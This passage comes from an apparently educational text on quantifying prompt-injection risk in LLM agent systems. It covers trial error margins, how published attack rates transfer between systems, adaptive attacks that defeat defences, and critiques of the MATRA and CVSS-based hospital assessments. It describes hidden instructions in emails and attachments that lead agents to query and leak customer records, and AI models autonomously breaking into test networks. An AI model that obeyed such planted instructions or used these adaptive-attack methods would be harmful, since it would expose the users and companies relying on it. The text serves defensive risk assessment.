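The probabilities used so far for the support desk are invented. A real company could get them from tests on its own system, attack success rates in published studies, or experts' ratings. Tests suit the steps that depend on the company's models and prompts, such as m, d and r. They are of little use for c, because no reasonable test would show how likely an attacker is to obtain a database credential. For c, the company needs incident records and experts, who might give a probability, a score under a standard such as CVSS, or a rating of low, moderate or high.

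Experts are usually unsure, so a range is more useful than a single figure. If they put c between 0.01 and 0.05, the probability at the root is between 0.22 and 0.25. The company can tolerate that much disagreement about c, but an error in m matters much more.

### The error margin of a small trial

To measure m, the company sends mails with hidden text to a copy of the desk and counts how often the mail agent obeys. Suppose it obeys 6 of 20 different mails. The measured rate p is 0.3, but another 20 mails might have produced 4 successes, or 9. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the margin for a small sample of n tries. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

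(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 successes in 20 tries, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.52. With the other leaves unchanged, the probability at the root could range from 0.15 to 0.35. If the company sent 200 mails and the agent obeyed 60, the interval for m would shrink to between 0.24 and 0.37.

Small trials are easiest to misread when every try has the same result. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra attacked a simulated company network. The model succeeded in all 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If its true success rate were only 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, because 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. So 12 out of 12 is good evidence of a rate above 78%, but not of a rate near 100%. By the same calculation,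 a filter that stops all of 20 test attacks could still let through up to 14% of such attacks. As a quick rule, after zero successes in n tries, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n.

These margins account only for chance variation, and they assume that the test mails resemble the ones a real attacker would send. Twenty copies of one text would test only that text. Even a single text can give different results on different days. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Some successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them on the same models. The company therefore needs many different texts and should run each more than once.

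### Why a rate from another system may not apply

Published rates take little effort to use and often come from far more attempts than one company could make. In the competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For agents that call tools, the average was 4.82%, with a 95% interval of only 4.68% to 4.96%. The desk's rate could still be far outside that interval, because the desk has a different model, prompt and set of tools.

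An attack's success rate depends heavily on the model it targets and on the model it first worked against. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A company that tested a strong model only with attacks collected from a weak one might wrongly conclude that the strong model was immune.

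Success rates also vary between sets of tools. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded 58% of the time in a Slack workspace, 19% in banking and 0% in an office suite. The attacker's goal matters too. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of agents that browse the web, attackers who could revise their texts got GPT-5.5 to change its answer in 81% of tasks and to change something in an application in 29%.

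A defence in the prompt can protect an agent better in some situations than in others. ICD, a defence in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adds to the prompt examples of an agent refusing to enter login details. An attack tuned to this defence succeeded in 46.7% of tests on login pages, but in 69.8% of tests overall.

The company also has to check what a study counted as success. Most scenarios in the competition required the agent both to take a harmful action and to hide it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and apparently hid it in about 53% of those, which gives the published 8.5%. On the desk, the attacker receives the reply and doesn't need the action hidden, so 16% would be the closer comparison. But the contestants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they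 had to trigger, while a customer writing to the desk would have to guess both.

### How realistic and reproducible the evidence is

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026) reviews 66 studies and looks closely at 22 in which researchers attacked agents and released at least some of their code, attack texts or data. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Sixteen tested single agents and six tested multi-agent systems. Ten of the 11 benchmarks in the review also have only single agents. The earlier surveys show a similar shortage of multi-agent evidence.

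Many of the rates are called "attack success", but the term can mean that a model wrote forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed something in an outside system. In AiTM, a multi-agent study, attackers intercept messages between agents and succeed if the agents swap the answer labels on a multiple-choice test. In MAMA, another multi-agent study, one agent tries to extract fake personal data from another. Agents arranged in a chain were especially vulnerable in AiTM but leaked relatively little in MAMA. These results don't conflict, because the studies measured different outcomes, and neither result is a good estimate of how often the desk's records agent would run a forbidden query.

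Baek and colleagues recommend counting three outcomes separately: the model's response changes, the agent's plan or action changes, and something unauthorised verifiably happens. On the desk, these would be the mail agent repeating the attacker's request, the records agent querying the wrong customer, and a record arriving in the attacker's mailbox. A study that measured only the first would greatly overstate the chance of the third.

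The test environments range from simulations to working services. MCPTox, a benchmark for tampered tool descriptions, uses 45 live tool servers, whereas Dziemian and colleagues often used tool results that were invented by a language model or prepared in advance. Most experiments are short, so they provide little evidence about the desk's route through memory.

An experiment may not be repeatable even when its code is released, because the result may depend on a commercial model that its provider has since changed, on an outside service, or on chance. The same model given the same prompt can also behave differently if its memory has different contents. Baek and colleagues recorded what each study had released but did not rerun the experiments, and they caution that their counts describe only the selected studies. They left out studies that released nothing, so the field as a whole may be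 harder to reproduce than their sample.

Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face, matter most but are among the hardest to repeat. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that researchers can reproduce almost none of them on a new model, because most of the attacks' developers withhold their code or attacking models to prevent misuse. The one open attack Kurakin and colleagues could run succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios, while their own version succeeded in 6.

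### Attackers who try again

Most published rates describe a single try. A step with probability p works at least once in n independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same calculation as for the ten campaigns against the whole desk. If a step works one time in ten, the probability that it works at least once is 0.65 in ten tries and 0.90 in 22. On the desk, the attacker has to send one more email for each extra try.

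Contestants broke 13 of Claude Opus 4.5's 37 scenarios at least once in about 12,000 attempts, although only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. Spread evenly, that would be about 324 attempts per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a scenario would remain unbroken only 20% of the time, and about 30 of the 37 would have been broken. The attempts were probably uneven, but the gap suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than the average and others much easier. A company that uses an average rate for repeated attempts in the formula will be wrong in both kinds of case, so it should measure its own rate.

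Repeated tries also give the company more chances to notice the attack. Suppose that each try works with probability 0.1, and that the company notices a failed try with probability 0.2 and then blocks the customer. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are blocked will succeed with probability 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36. Without detection, the same attacker would eventually succeed.

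### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker can also learn from each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against attacks that do this. Its automated attacks propose a batch of texts, score how close each comes to working, keep the best and use them to write the next batch. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 entrants in a contest together succeeded in all of them.

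Studies from 2026 find similar gaps on newer models and other kinds of agents. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* tests attacks delivered through the web pages that agents view, and *AutoDojo* introduces a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence.

| Source | Defence or model | Fixed attacks succeed | Adapted attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
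| Nasr and colleagues | Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% |
| *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* | SnapGuard, on one type of web agent | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard, a detector | 0% | 28.0% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
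| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* | Progent, which checks tool calls outside the model | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The GPT-5.5 figure reflects both repetition and adaptation, since attackers had up to 64 tries at each task. Repetition alone could have raised the success rate from 0.49% to at most about 27%, so adaptation must account for much of the rest. Success against PIGuard also depends on the attacker. *AutoDojo* got past it 28% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues, who gave their search the detector's confidence scores, succeeded 71% of the time on a different set-up.

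Progent is the exception in the table. It also held in *AutoDojo*, where four other defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks did not. The evidence is thin, because the test in the last row used a single hand-written attack. A failed attack can also mean that the attacker was weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method against prompt injection, tried an automated attack that in most cases had no successes to learn from. The paper declines to count this as evidence that the method resists adaptive attackers.

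Kurakin and colleagues measured how much the attacker's ability matters. In November 2026, they set 16 cooperating agents to attack each of several models in 100 scenarios, where success meant getting the model to make a harmless but unrelated tool call. Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model, resisted 150 attempts in every scenario when older Gemini models ran the attack. When Gemini 4 Argon itself ran the attack, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full budget of 320. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, so these rates are for the model alone.

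A customer of the desk would see only its replies, not a detector's scores, and might never match these attackers. But they could build their own copy of the desk with the same model and practise on that. The company should therefore record two values for a defended leaf, one for fixed attacks and one for adaptive attacks. Suppose a filter cuts m from 0.3 to 0.03 in a test with known texts. The root falls from 0.227 to 0.08, and the filter looks well worth buying. If an adaptive attacker can raise m back to 0.27, the root is 0.21 and the filter does very little against that attacker.

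### Skill and cost ratings that go out of date

Ratings of the skill an attack requires assume that skilled people are scarce and expensive, and AI is making that assumption unreliable. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run, without human help, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

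*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company might be harder to break into. Even so, an analyst who had assumed such an intrusion needed a well-paid team of specialists would now have to lower the estimates of both skill and cost.

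*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency found that the attacks exploited only known weaknesses. Because attacks had become faster and cheaper, a company's ratings can go out of date even if its system hasn't changed.

On the desk, this affects t and c more than m, because t and c require the attacker to break into a supplier or obtain a credential. Suppose AI cuts the cost of t from $5,000 to $400. The cheapest attack still costs $300, but an attacker with less than $1,000 can now also try the tampered description, which raises their chance of success from 0.176 to 0.212. More people would also be able to try it, and neither figure measures that increase.

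Attack success rates can also fall over time. Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted only 17% of the attacks run by a model of its own kind, and Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of them. Each value in the tree therefore needs a date, the model version tested and a description of the attacker, because a rating such as "skill 4" is hard to check a year later without them.

### Running whole routes

Accurate leaf values can still give the wrong answer if the tree combines them incorrectly. To check this, the company can run a whole route on a copy of the desk filled with fake customer records. The test starts with the attacker's mail, and the attack counts as successful only if a fake record arrives in a test mailbox. The copy must have no path to real systems, especially if AI agents carry out the attack, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

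The step rates for {m, d, e} multiply to 0.12, so the company should see about 12 successes in 100 full runs, and usually between 6 and 18. If it sees 25, the steps probably tend to succeed together. If it sees 2, something may be changing the text between steps. For example, the mail agent might summarise the request and leave out the customer's name before passing it to the coordinator. By logging each step, the company could find where the full runs differ from the measured rates.

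The company also needs enough runs here. If the true success rate is 0.12, it would see no successes in 20 runs about 8% of the time, so 20 failures would not show that the tree's estimate for the route is too high. Long routes have low probabilities and need many runs. The company can use fewer runs if it starts halfway, by placing the attacker's text directly in shared memory and measuring how often r and e follow. This cannot replace a full run, because text that a tester types into memory may differ from what the mail agent would have written there.

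### Attacks that are not in the tree

Running known routes cannot reveal missing ones, so to find those the company should give testers only the root goal and let them choose how to reach it, as AISI did with its models. After each test, the analyst marks each leaf true or false according to whether its step happened, then evaluates the tree's formula. If the testers got the records but the formula is false, the tree is missing a branch. An attack through a customer's delivery note, for instance, might make only e true. The analyst should add the new route even if the company repairs the fault the same day, then look for other places where the same mistake could occur.

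If the formula is true but no record got out, either a leaf is too loosely defined or an AND node is missing a step.

AISI's network is a good example of a missing branch. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says that the network had undergone threat modelling and a security design review, and that it had no deliberate route in, but the models still found routes. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router also let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines. A tree drawn from the design would have shown compromising those machines as a necessary step, and the analyst would have trusted a boundary that did not exist in the running system.

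If testers make 30 successful attacks and all of them fit the tree, the tree probably omits less than 10% of successful attacks, by the same 3/n rule. This estimate applies only to attackers who resemble the testers.

### When to measure again and when to redraw

Some changes to a system alter only the values of the leaves, while others create new routes. Baek and colleagues list the details researchers should record to make an agent experiment repeatable, including the model's version and settings, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and the connections between agents. A change to any of these is also a reason for a company to review its tree.

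| Change | Effect on the desk's tree |
|---|---|
| New model, setting or prompt | The routes usually stay the same, but m, d, r and t need new tests |
| New tool, or a new version of one | It may bring in strangers' text, such as delivery notes, or offer another way out |
| Wider permission | It may shorten a route; if the mail agent could query the database itself, the attacker would no longer need d |
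| New agent | The analyst has to check every boundary between it and the existing agents, tools and memory |
| New connection or shared memory | Text may reach a privileged agent without passing the old checks |
| Cheaper or more capable attack tools | Costs and skill ratings need revision, and so do rates for adaptive attacks |

Some changes happen without the company's knowledge, for instance when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. The company can detect many of these by running a small, fixed set of attacks every week and investigating any sudden change in the results. It should not use that set to estimate m, because a model can learn to resist familiar attack texts while remaining vulnerable to new ones.

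## Two published assessments, of a personal assistant and a hospital assistant

Two assessments published in 2026 start with a system diagram and end with a score for each defence. Van hamme and colleagues assessed a personal assistant in May, and Nagaraja and Bahsi assessed a hospital assistant in two papers in March. Both teams used expert ratings instead of measured success rates, and took the easiest alternative at an OR node and the hardest requirement at an AND node. MATRA, the method for the personal assistant, mostly recommends closing the channels through which data leaves, while the hospital method gives most of its credit to securing the accounts and connections through which an attacker gets in.

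### The personal assistant

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant built around one LLM agent that can run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, send messages and keep a long-term memory. Van hamme and colleagues model a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and instructs the agent through Telegram. An email plugin lets the agent answer customers' support mail. The agent can also query the production database, which the booking website, payment system and reporting dashboard share. Its workspace holds a file of database credentials and other keys. OpenClaw can run commands inside a sandbox, a container isolated from the rest of the machine, but the sandbox is off by default.

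The team lists seven assets and derives nine harmful scenarios from them, such as leaked keys, corrupted bookings and customers tricked by messages the agent sends. Eight have a High impact, which means they cause major disruption or loss and recovering from them is slow or perhaps impossible. The ninth, poisoning of the agent's memory, has a Moderate impact. The possible causes are a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with low to moderate capability, and accident.

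The scenarios agree well with a separate investigation of attacks on OpenClaw by MITRE (2026). It found that common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, tool calls and changes to the agent's configuration, all of which MATRA's trees cover.

### From ratings to a risk score

MATRA rates each attack step twice. Capability fit compares the attacker's ability with the skill the step needs. It is High if the attacker is skilled enough, Moderate if they fall one level short and Low if they fall two levels short. Residual likelihood is the chance that the step succeeds against the controls already in place, so a step that no control hinders gets a High. A lookup table combines the two ratings:

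| Capability fit | Residual likelihood Low | Residual likelihood Moderate | Residual likelihood High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

The analyst combines the steps by the minimum-of-maximums rule described earlier, then multiplies the resulting likelihood by the impact, counting Low as 1, Moderate as 2 and High as 3. A High-impact scenario can therefore score only 3, 6 or 9, so a control that makes the attack less likely cannot bring the score below 3, which is Moderate risk in MATRA.

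### Customer data: why the sandbox did not lower the score

In the scenario that Van hamme and colleagues describe most fully, a malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment to a support email. The agent reads the attachment, queries other customers' records and sends them out. To succeed, the attacker must both manipulate the agent and get the data out. Both objectives rate High in the default setup, and the risk is 9.

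The team then switches on the sandbox with its network access disabled. A shell command inside the sandbox can no longer send data to an outside server, but the risk stays at 9 because the tool that sends mail runs outside the sandbox, and the agent can also leak the data through an image link in its Telegram reply, as in the desk's leaf f. The attacker will use whichever route is easiest, so closing one doesn't change the maximum.

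To reach 3, the developer also needs a list of permitted mail recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites links containing encoded data before a reply reaches the messaging app. The first objective stays at High throughout because reading customers' mail is the agent's job, and all of the improvement comes from the second objective.

The general lesson is convincing, but the 3 is probably too low, for three reasons.

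- **The attacker is a customer.** A recipient list stops mail to a stranger's address. But the agent has to answer customers, so the attacker may well be on the list and could receive the records in an ordinary reply.
- **The browser also runs outside the sandbox.** An appendix to the assessment confirms this and notes that the browser's ways of sending data out survive network isolation. Neither of the two added controls covers the browser.
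- **The lookup table can give 6.** If a step needs only low skill, even a customer with low capability has a High fit. With a Low residual likelihood, the table then returns Moderate, and the risk is 6. It returns Low only if every way out needs more than low skill, although the team describes an attack that takes little more than a convincing message.

Taking the lower of the two ratings, a simpler rule, would give the published 3, and this is in effect how MATRA treats accidents. A company adopting the method should decide which rule to use, because the same controls leave a risk of 3 under this rule and 6 under the other.

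The sandbox test also has an unstated exception. A container with no network access could not normally reach a database over the network, so the attack would fail at the query. The team assumes the database stays reachable, since the tool would be useless otherwise.

### Two risks to the same database

The appendix covers two more scenarios, and each needs a different control. In the first, a competitor puts hidden instructions on a web page that the developer asks the agent to research. The instructions make the agent run a query so large that it exhausts the database's capacity and takes the booking platform down. Time limits on queries, a cost check before each query runs and a cap on connections reduce the risk from 9 to 3.

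The lookup problem is worse here because the competitor has moderate capability. Under the table, the likelihood falls to Low only if writing an expensive query needs high skill, which seems unlikely. A strict reading of the table would give 6.

The second scenario involves a mistake by the agent rather than an attack. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, but the agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels every booking of that age. Customers get false cancellation notices, the payment system attempts refunds, and the dashboard shows the wrong revenue. Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of such a mistake as Moderate and the impact as High, which gives a risk score of 6. If the agent's database account has read-only access, the query changes nothing and the score falls to 3.

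The paper's impact table, however, rates accidental damage to the database as Moderate and only deliberate damage as High. The scenario is rated High because MATRA rates each scenario at the worst level across all its causes. With the accidental rating, the risk would start at 4 and fall to 2. The read-only account would still be worth having, but a developer might rank this scenario lower against others.

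A read-only account also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. For a developer who wants the agent to cancel bookings, it is more practical to follow the team's other suggestion and have the agent prepare the change and a person confirm it before the database makes it permanent. The agent may also find a way around the read-only restriction if it can read the file of production credentials in the workspace and those credentials allow writing.

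Ratings such as "Low after the control" depend on the control working as designed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classified 470 security advisories for OpenClaw and found recurring flaws in several layers, including errors in how the software parses commands when deciding whether to allow them. Attackers can combine flaws from different layers because no single boundary enforces trust. A developer who rates a control as effective should therefore test it on the installed version.

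Van hamme and colleagues have not yet tested MATRA on a system with several agents. On the support desk, an analyst could make "fool the mail agent" and "fool the records agent" separate objectives. The minimum would then show which agent is harder to fool, but it would not show that fooling both is harder than fooling either one alone.

### The hospital assistant and its first scores

The hospital system answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application passes each question to an orchestrator, an LLM agent that plans the work, calls tools and prepares prompts for the main language model. The orchestrator can use patient records and outside services such as translators and medical knowledge bases. Nagaraja and Bahsi draw eight boundaries, around users, the records platform, external resources, the orchestrator, interaction with the model, external communication, model management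 and logging. The attacker's goal is to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records or make the records unavailable.

The trees in both assessments combine conventional attacks, such as stolen logins, with prompt injection and attacks on the model's training. An attacker may need to break in by conventional means before attacking the model, and a list that separated the categories would not show this dependency.

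The first paper scores only the medical goal in detail. It multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20, corrupted medication advice 4 × 4 = 16, unauthorised procedures 3 × 4 = 12, and information from one patient's session affecting another's care 3 × 3 = 9. The likelihood depends on how much medical and technical knowledge the easiest attack needs, so prompt injection, which needs little of either, gets a 4.

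These scores separate the four risks clearly, but they rest on the judgement of two researchers, Nagaraja and Bahsi, who leave checking by clinicians and security experts to later work. Because the impact scale measures clinical harm, a leak that embarrassed thousands of patients without affecting their treatment would score 1. Assessing the goal of protecting records would therefore need a separate scale.

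### Scoring steps with CVSS

The second paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, replaces the likelihood scale with part of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The exploitability of a step is:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains CVSS, fixes the value of each factor:

| Factor | What it measures | Values |
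|---|---|---|
| AV, attack vector | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physical 0.2 |
| AC, attack complexity | Whether success depends on conditions the attacker cannot control | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| PR, privileges required | What access the attacker must already have | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| UI, user interaction | Whether another person must do something | None 0.85; required 0.62 |

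The easiest possible step works over the network, has low complexity, and needs no privileges or help from a user. This is written (N, L, N, N), and E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The PR values assume, as the hospital study does throughout, that a flaw affects only resources under the same security authority.

To score a leaf, the analyst looks for a published software flaw that resembles the attack step and copies its four factors. If several flaws fit, the analyst uses the worst. If none fits, as often happens with attacks specific to LLMs, the analyst adapts the factors of a similar flaw and records the reasoning. This method makes the ratings easy to audit, but each score describes a flaw in another product and may not suit the hospital's system.

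The analyst takes the highest E among the children at an OR node and the lowest at an AND node. Each attack path is a sequential AND of preconditions and execution, so its score is the lower of the two parts' scores, after an adjustment to the execution step.

Impact enters only at the root, because the same stolen login can serve several goals with different consequences. Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) each count as 0, 0.22 or 0.56, and the final score is:

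Base = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + E

The analyst rounds this up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. For each goal, the study sets one of the three properties to 0.56 and the others to 0, which always gives an impact of 3.60.

### Hardening the prompt-injection branch

In the tree, an attacker attempting prompt injection must first compromise the channel that carries prompts to the model. The attacker can do this in five ways.

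| Precondition | E before | Control | E after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijack a user's account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived sessions | 0.71 |
| Hijack a user's machine | 3.89 | Tying each session to an approved device | 1.62 |
| Be a malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Permissions limited by role | 1.23 |
| Steal a session or API key | 2.07 | Keys with narrower permissions | 0.90 |
| Intercept the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

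The easiest precondition and the execution step (injecting a prompt directly or through an outside source) both score 3.89. The path also scores 3.89, and the base score is 3.60 + 3.89, rounded up to 7.5.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* compares four sets of defences. Costs range from level 1, a minor configuration change, to level 4, an organisation-wide programme.

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Base score | Cost levels |
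|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Approved devices only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| All five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Execution only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| All preconditions, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The execution-only defences clean up the incoming text, separate instructions from data and block attempts to override instructions. Human approval does not change the path score once the company has hardened the preconditions, although Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend it as a last check on dangerous actions.

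The leaf scores show that some of the expensive controls are unnecessary by the method's measure. Software that detects attacks on users' machines has a cost level of 2 and lowers the score for hijacking a machine to 2.22. Tying sessions to approved devices has a cost level of 3 and lowers that score to 1.62. The path score is 2.84 with either control, because hijacking an account is now the easiest route. Short-lived sessions alone would lower the score for hijacking an account to 1.62, so multi-factor login makes no difference to the final score of the fully hardened path. A hospital would be unwise to drop multi-factor login for that reason, since it closes a route that the path score doesn't reflect because the score is a maximum.

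The shape of the tree is a bigger problem. It puts indirect injection behind the same five preconditions, even though an attacker who plants instructions in an outside knowledge base does not need to hijack a user or intercept a session. In their first paper, Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate indirect injection with a different precondition, the use of unsanitised outside content. If indirect injection had its own branch with that precondition, hardening the other five would not affect it. The branch could still score as high as 3.89, and the reported 1.62 would cover only attackers who come in through the prompt channel.

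How much the execution defences lower the score also depends on how the analyst interprets attack complexity. FIRST reserves "low" for attacks where the attacker can expect repeatable success. Most attempts in the public competition from the previous section failed, so an analyst could reasonably rate the complexity of prompt injection as high from the start. The path's score would then start at 2.22, and the execution defences would not lower it, because they only change complexity from low to high. Because attack complexity has only two values, the score also cannot reflect the difference between a weak filter and a strong one.

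Nagaraja and Bahsi leave monitoring out of their score. They treat alerts, logs and frequent key changes as useful additions, but don't score them because they don't make a single attempt harder. The score therefore omits a large part of the defence against attacks that need many attempts.

### The majority rule for attack complexity

Nagaraja and Bahsi's adjustment to the execution step contains an error that can make a system look safer than it is. They reason that an attacker who got in easily will probably find the next step easy too, while one who depended on rare timing may find it hard. They therefore replace the execution step's own complexity rating with the rating that most of the preconditions have. They count a tie as high complexity and call this conservative.

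One of their examples has two alternative preconditions, both of low complexity, and an execution step scored (N, L, L, N), so that E = 2.84. The defender hardens one precondition and raises its complexity to high. There is now one of each, the tie counts as high, and the execution step becomes (N, H, L, N):

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62

If the untouched precondition is at least as easy as the execution step was, the path also falls from 2.84 to 1.62. With the study's usual impact, the base score drops from 6.5 to 5.3. But the path should still score 2.84, because the attacker can use the other precondition, which is as easy as before and leads to the same execution step.

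On the support desk, the two preconditions might be getting a request through the coordinator and leaving text in shared memory. If the company added a strict check to the coordinator, the majority rule would lower the score of the records agent's forbidden query, even though an attacker who went through shared memory would bypass that check.

"Conservative" in a risk assessment normally means assuming the worse case, which here is low complexity. Changing how the rule treats ties would fix this example but not the rule. Suppose a path has one easy precondition and an analyst finds two more that are difficult. Most of the preconditions are now high complexity, so the score falls because the analyst found more ways to attack. The rule can also overstate the risk, since it rates a difficult execution step as "low complexity" if most of the preconditions are easy.

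The solution is to score the execution step separately after each precondition and then take the attacker's best option:

E(path) = maximum over preconditions p of min(E(p), E(execution after p))

In the example, the hardened route scores at most 1.62 and the untouched one 2.84, so the path's score stays at 2.84. The published results for prompt injection do not change under this formula, because the preconditions alone limit the path's score to 1.62 in the fully hardened case, and the 2.22 in the execution-only case comes from defences on the execution step itself. The error would affect a defender who applied the method to another system, especially one with only two or three ways in.

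Taking the minimum of preconditions and execution can also understate risk when the first step supplies what the second needs. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* gives an example in which one flaw lets a remote attacker run code if a user helps, and another lets someone with a local account take full control. The second flaw alone has an exploitability of 1.83, mostly because it needs local access, but the first flaw provides that access. FIRST accepts scoring the chain with the exploitability of the first flaw, 2.84, and the impact of the second, for a base score of 8.8. The hospital method would use the lower exploitability, 1.83, for a base score of 7.8. The prompt-injection branch avoids this problem because its execution step requires no privileges.

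### Why most branches score 7.5

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* scores 15 branches across the three goals before any defences are applied. Thirteen of them score 7.5, including prompt injection, faulty orchestration and tampering with the model. The other two are interception of a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the system with prompts, at 6.5.

Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that this follows from two deliberate choices. They study systems that attackers can reach over a network, usually without privileges or a user's help, and they give each goal one dominant kind of harm. They expect serious scenarios to have similar scores before anyone has chosen defences. They add that the score is mainly for comparing defences, and that the trees show differences the score doesn't. For instance, prompt injection and faulty orchestration both score 7.5, but the trees point to users' devices and weak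 prompt defences for the first, and to integrity checks inside the orchestrator for the second.

The explanation is correct, but it also implies that the scores would look much the same for many different systems. With one High impact and the scope fixed, the highest score the formula can produce is 7.5. A branch reaches that maximum if just one precondition and one execution step have the easiest rating, and picking the worst matching flaw for every leaf makes this likely.

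An earlier study by Bahar and Wazan found that CVSS scores varied too little to distinguish attacks on LLMs. Nagaraja and Bahsi hoped to solve this by scoring whole paths, but this mostly did not work before risk treatment. A hospital with 13 equal scores would need another way to decide which branch to work on first. The scale from their first paper would help more at that stage, although its numbers are more subjective.

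Comparing scores before and after a defence is a better use of the method, though still a rough one. CVSS points are not probabilities, so an E of 1.62 does not mean that an attack is 42% as likely as one at 3.89. FIRST says that CVSS measures the severity of a flaw and warns against using it alone to assess risk. FIRST also puts defences specific to one organisation in a separate set of "environmental" factors, so the hospital study's scores with defences in place are not base scores as FIRST defines them.

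### What each method would tell the support desk

The two methods differ most clearly when used to score the same defences. The table applies both methods to the desk's route through the agents, where the attacker is a customer with low capability. The ratings are invented for illustration, on the assumption that anyone can send the first mail, that hiding text in it takes little skill, and that a leak of customer records has a High impact.

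| Change to the desk | MATRA risk | Hospital method's base score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7.5 |
| A filter for hidden text, which an adaptive attacker can defeat | 9 | 5.9 |
| A check that keeps other customers' data out of mail | 9 | 7.5 |
| The same check, plus removal of links from replies | 6 or 3 | 7.5 |
| A database credential limited to the customer whose case is open | 6 or 3 | 7.5 or 4.9 |

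The alternatives in the MATRA column depend on whether the company uses the lookup table or the lower of the two ratings. Adding the filter does not change the MATRA result, because residual likelihood stays High if attackers can get past it. The filter does lower the score under the hospital method, which counts it as added complexity. Given the evidence from adaptive attacks, the MATRA result is the safer one to assume when the attacker is determined, although the filter may still stop careless attackers.

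The hospital method has no separate step for getting data out, because its attacker is usually in a session with the assistant and can read the answer there. If the method were applied to the desk, the checks on mail and links would have no leaf to attach to. Nagaraja and Bahsi recognise controls that limit damage by narrowing the data within reach, but they hold impact fixed when they compare defences. The narrower database credential therefore leaves the score at 7.5, unless the analyst counts it as a high privilege that the attacker must already have, which lowers the score to 4.9. Using the method here requires care because it can miss the benefit of narrowing the broad credential, on which all seven of the desk's routes depend.

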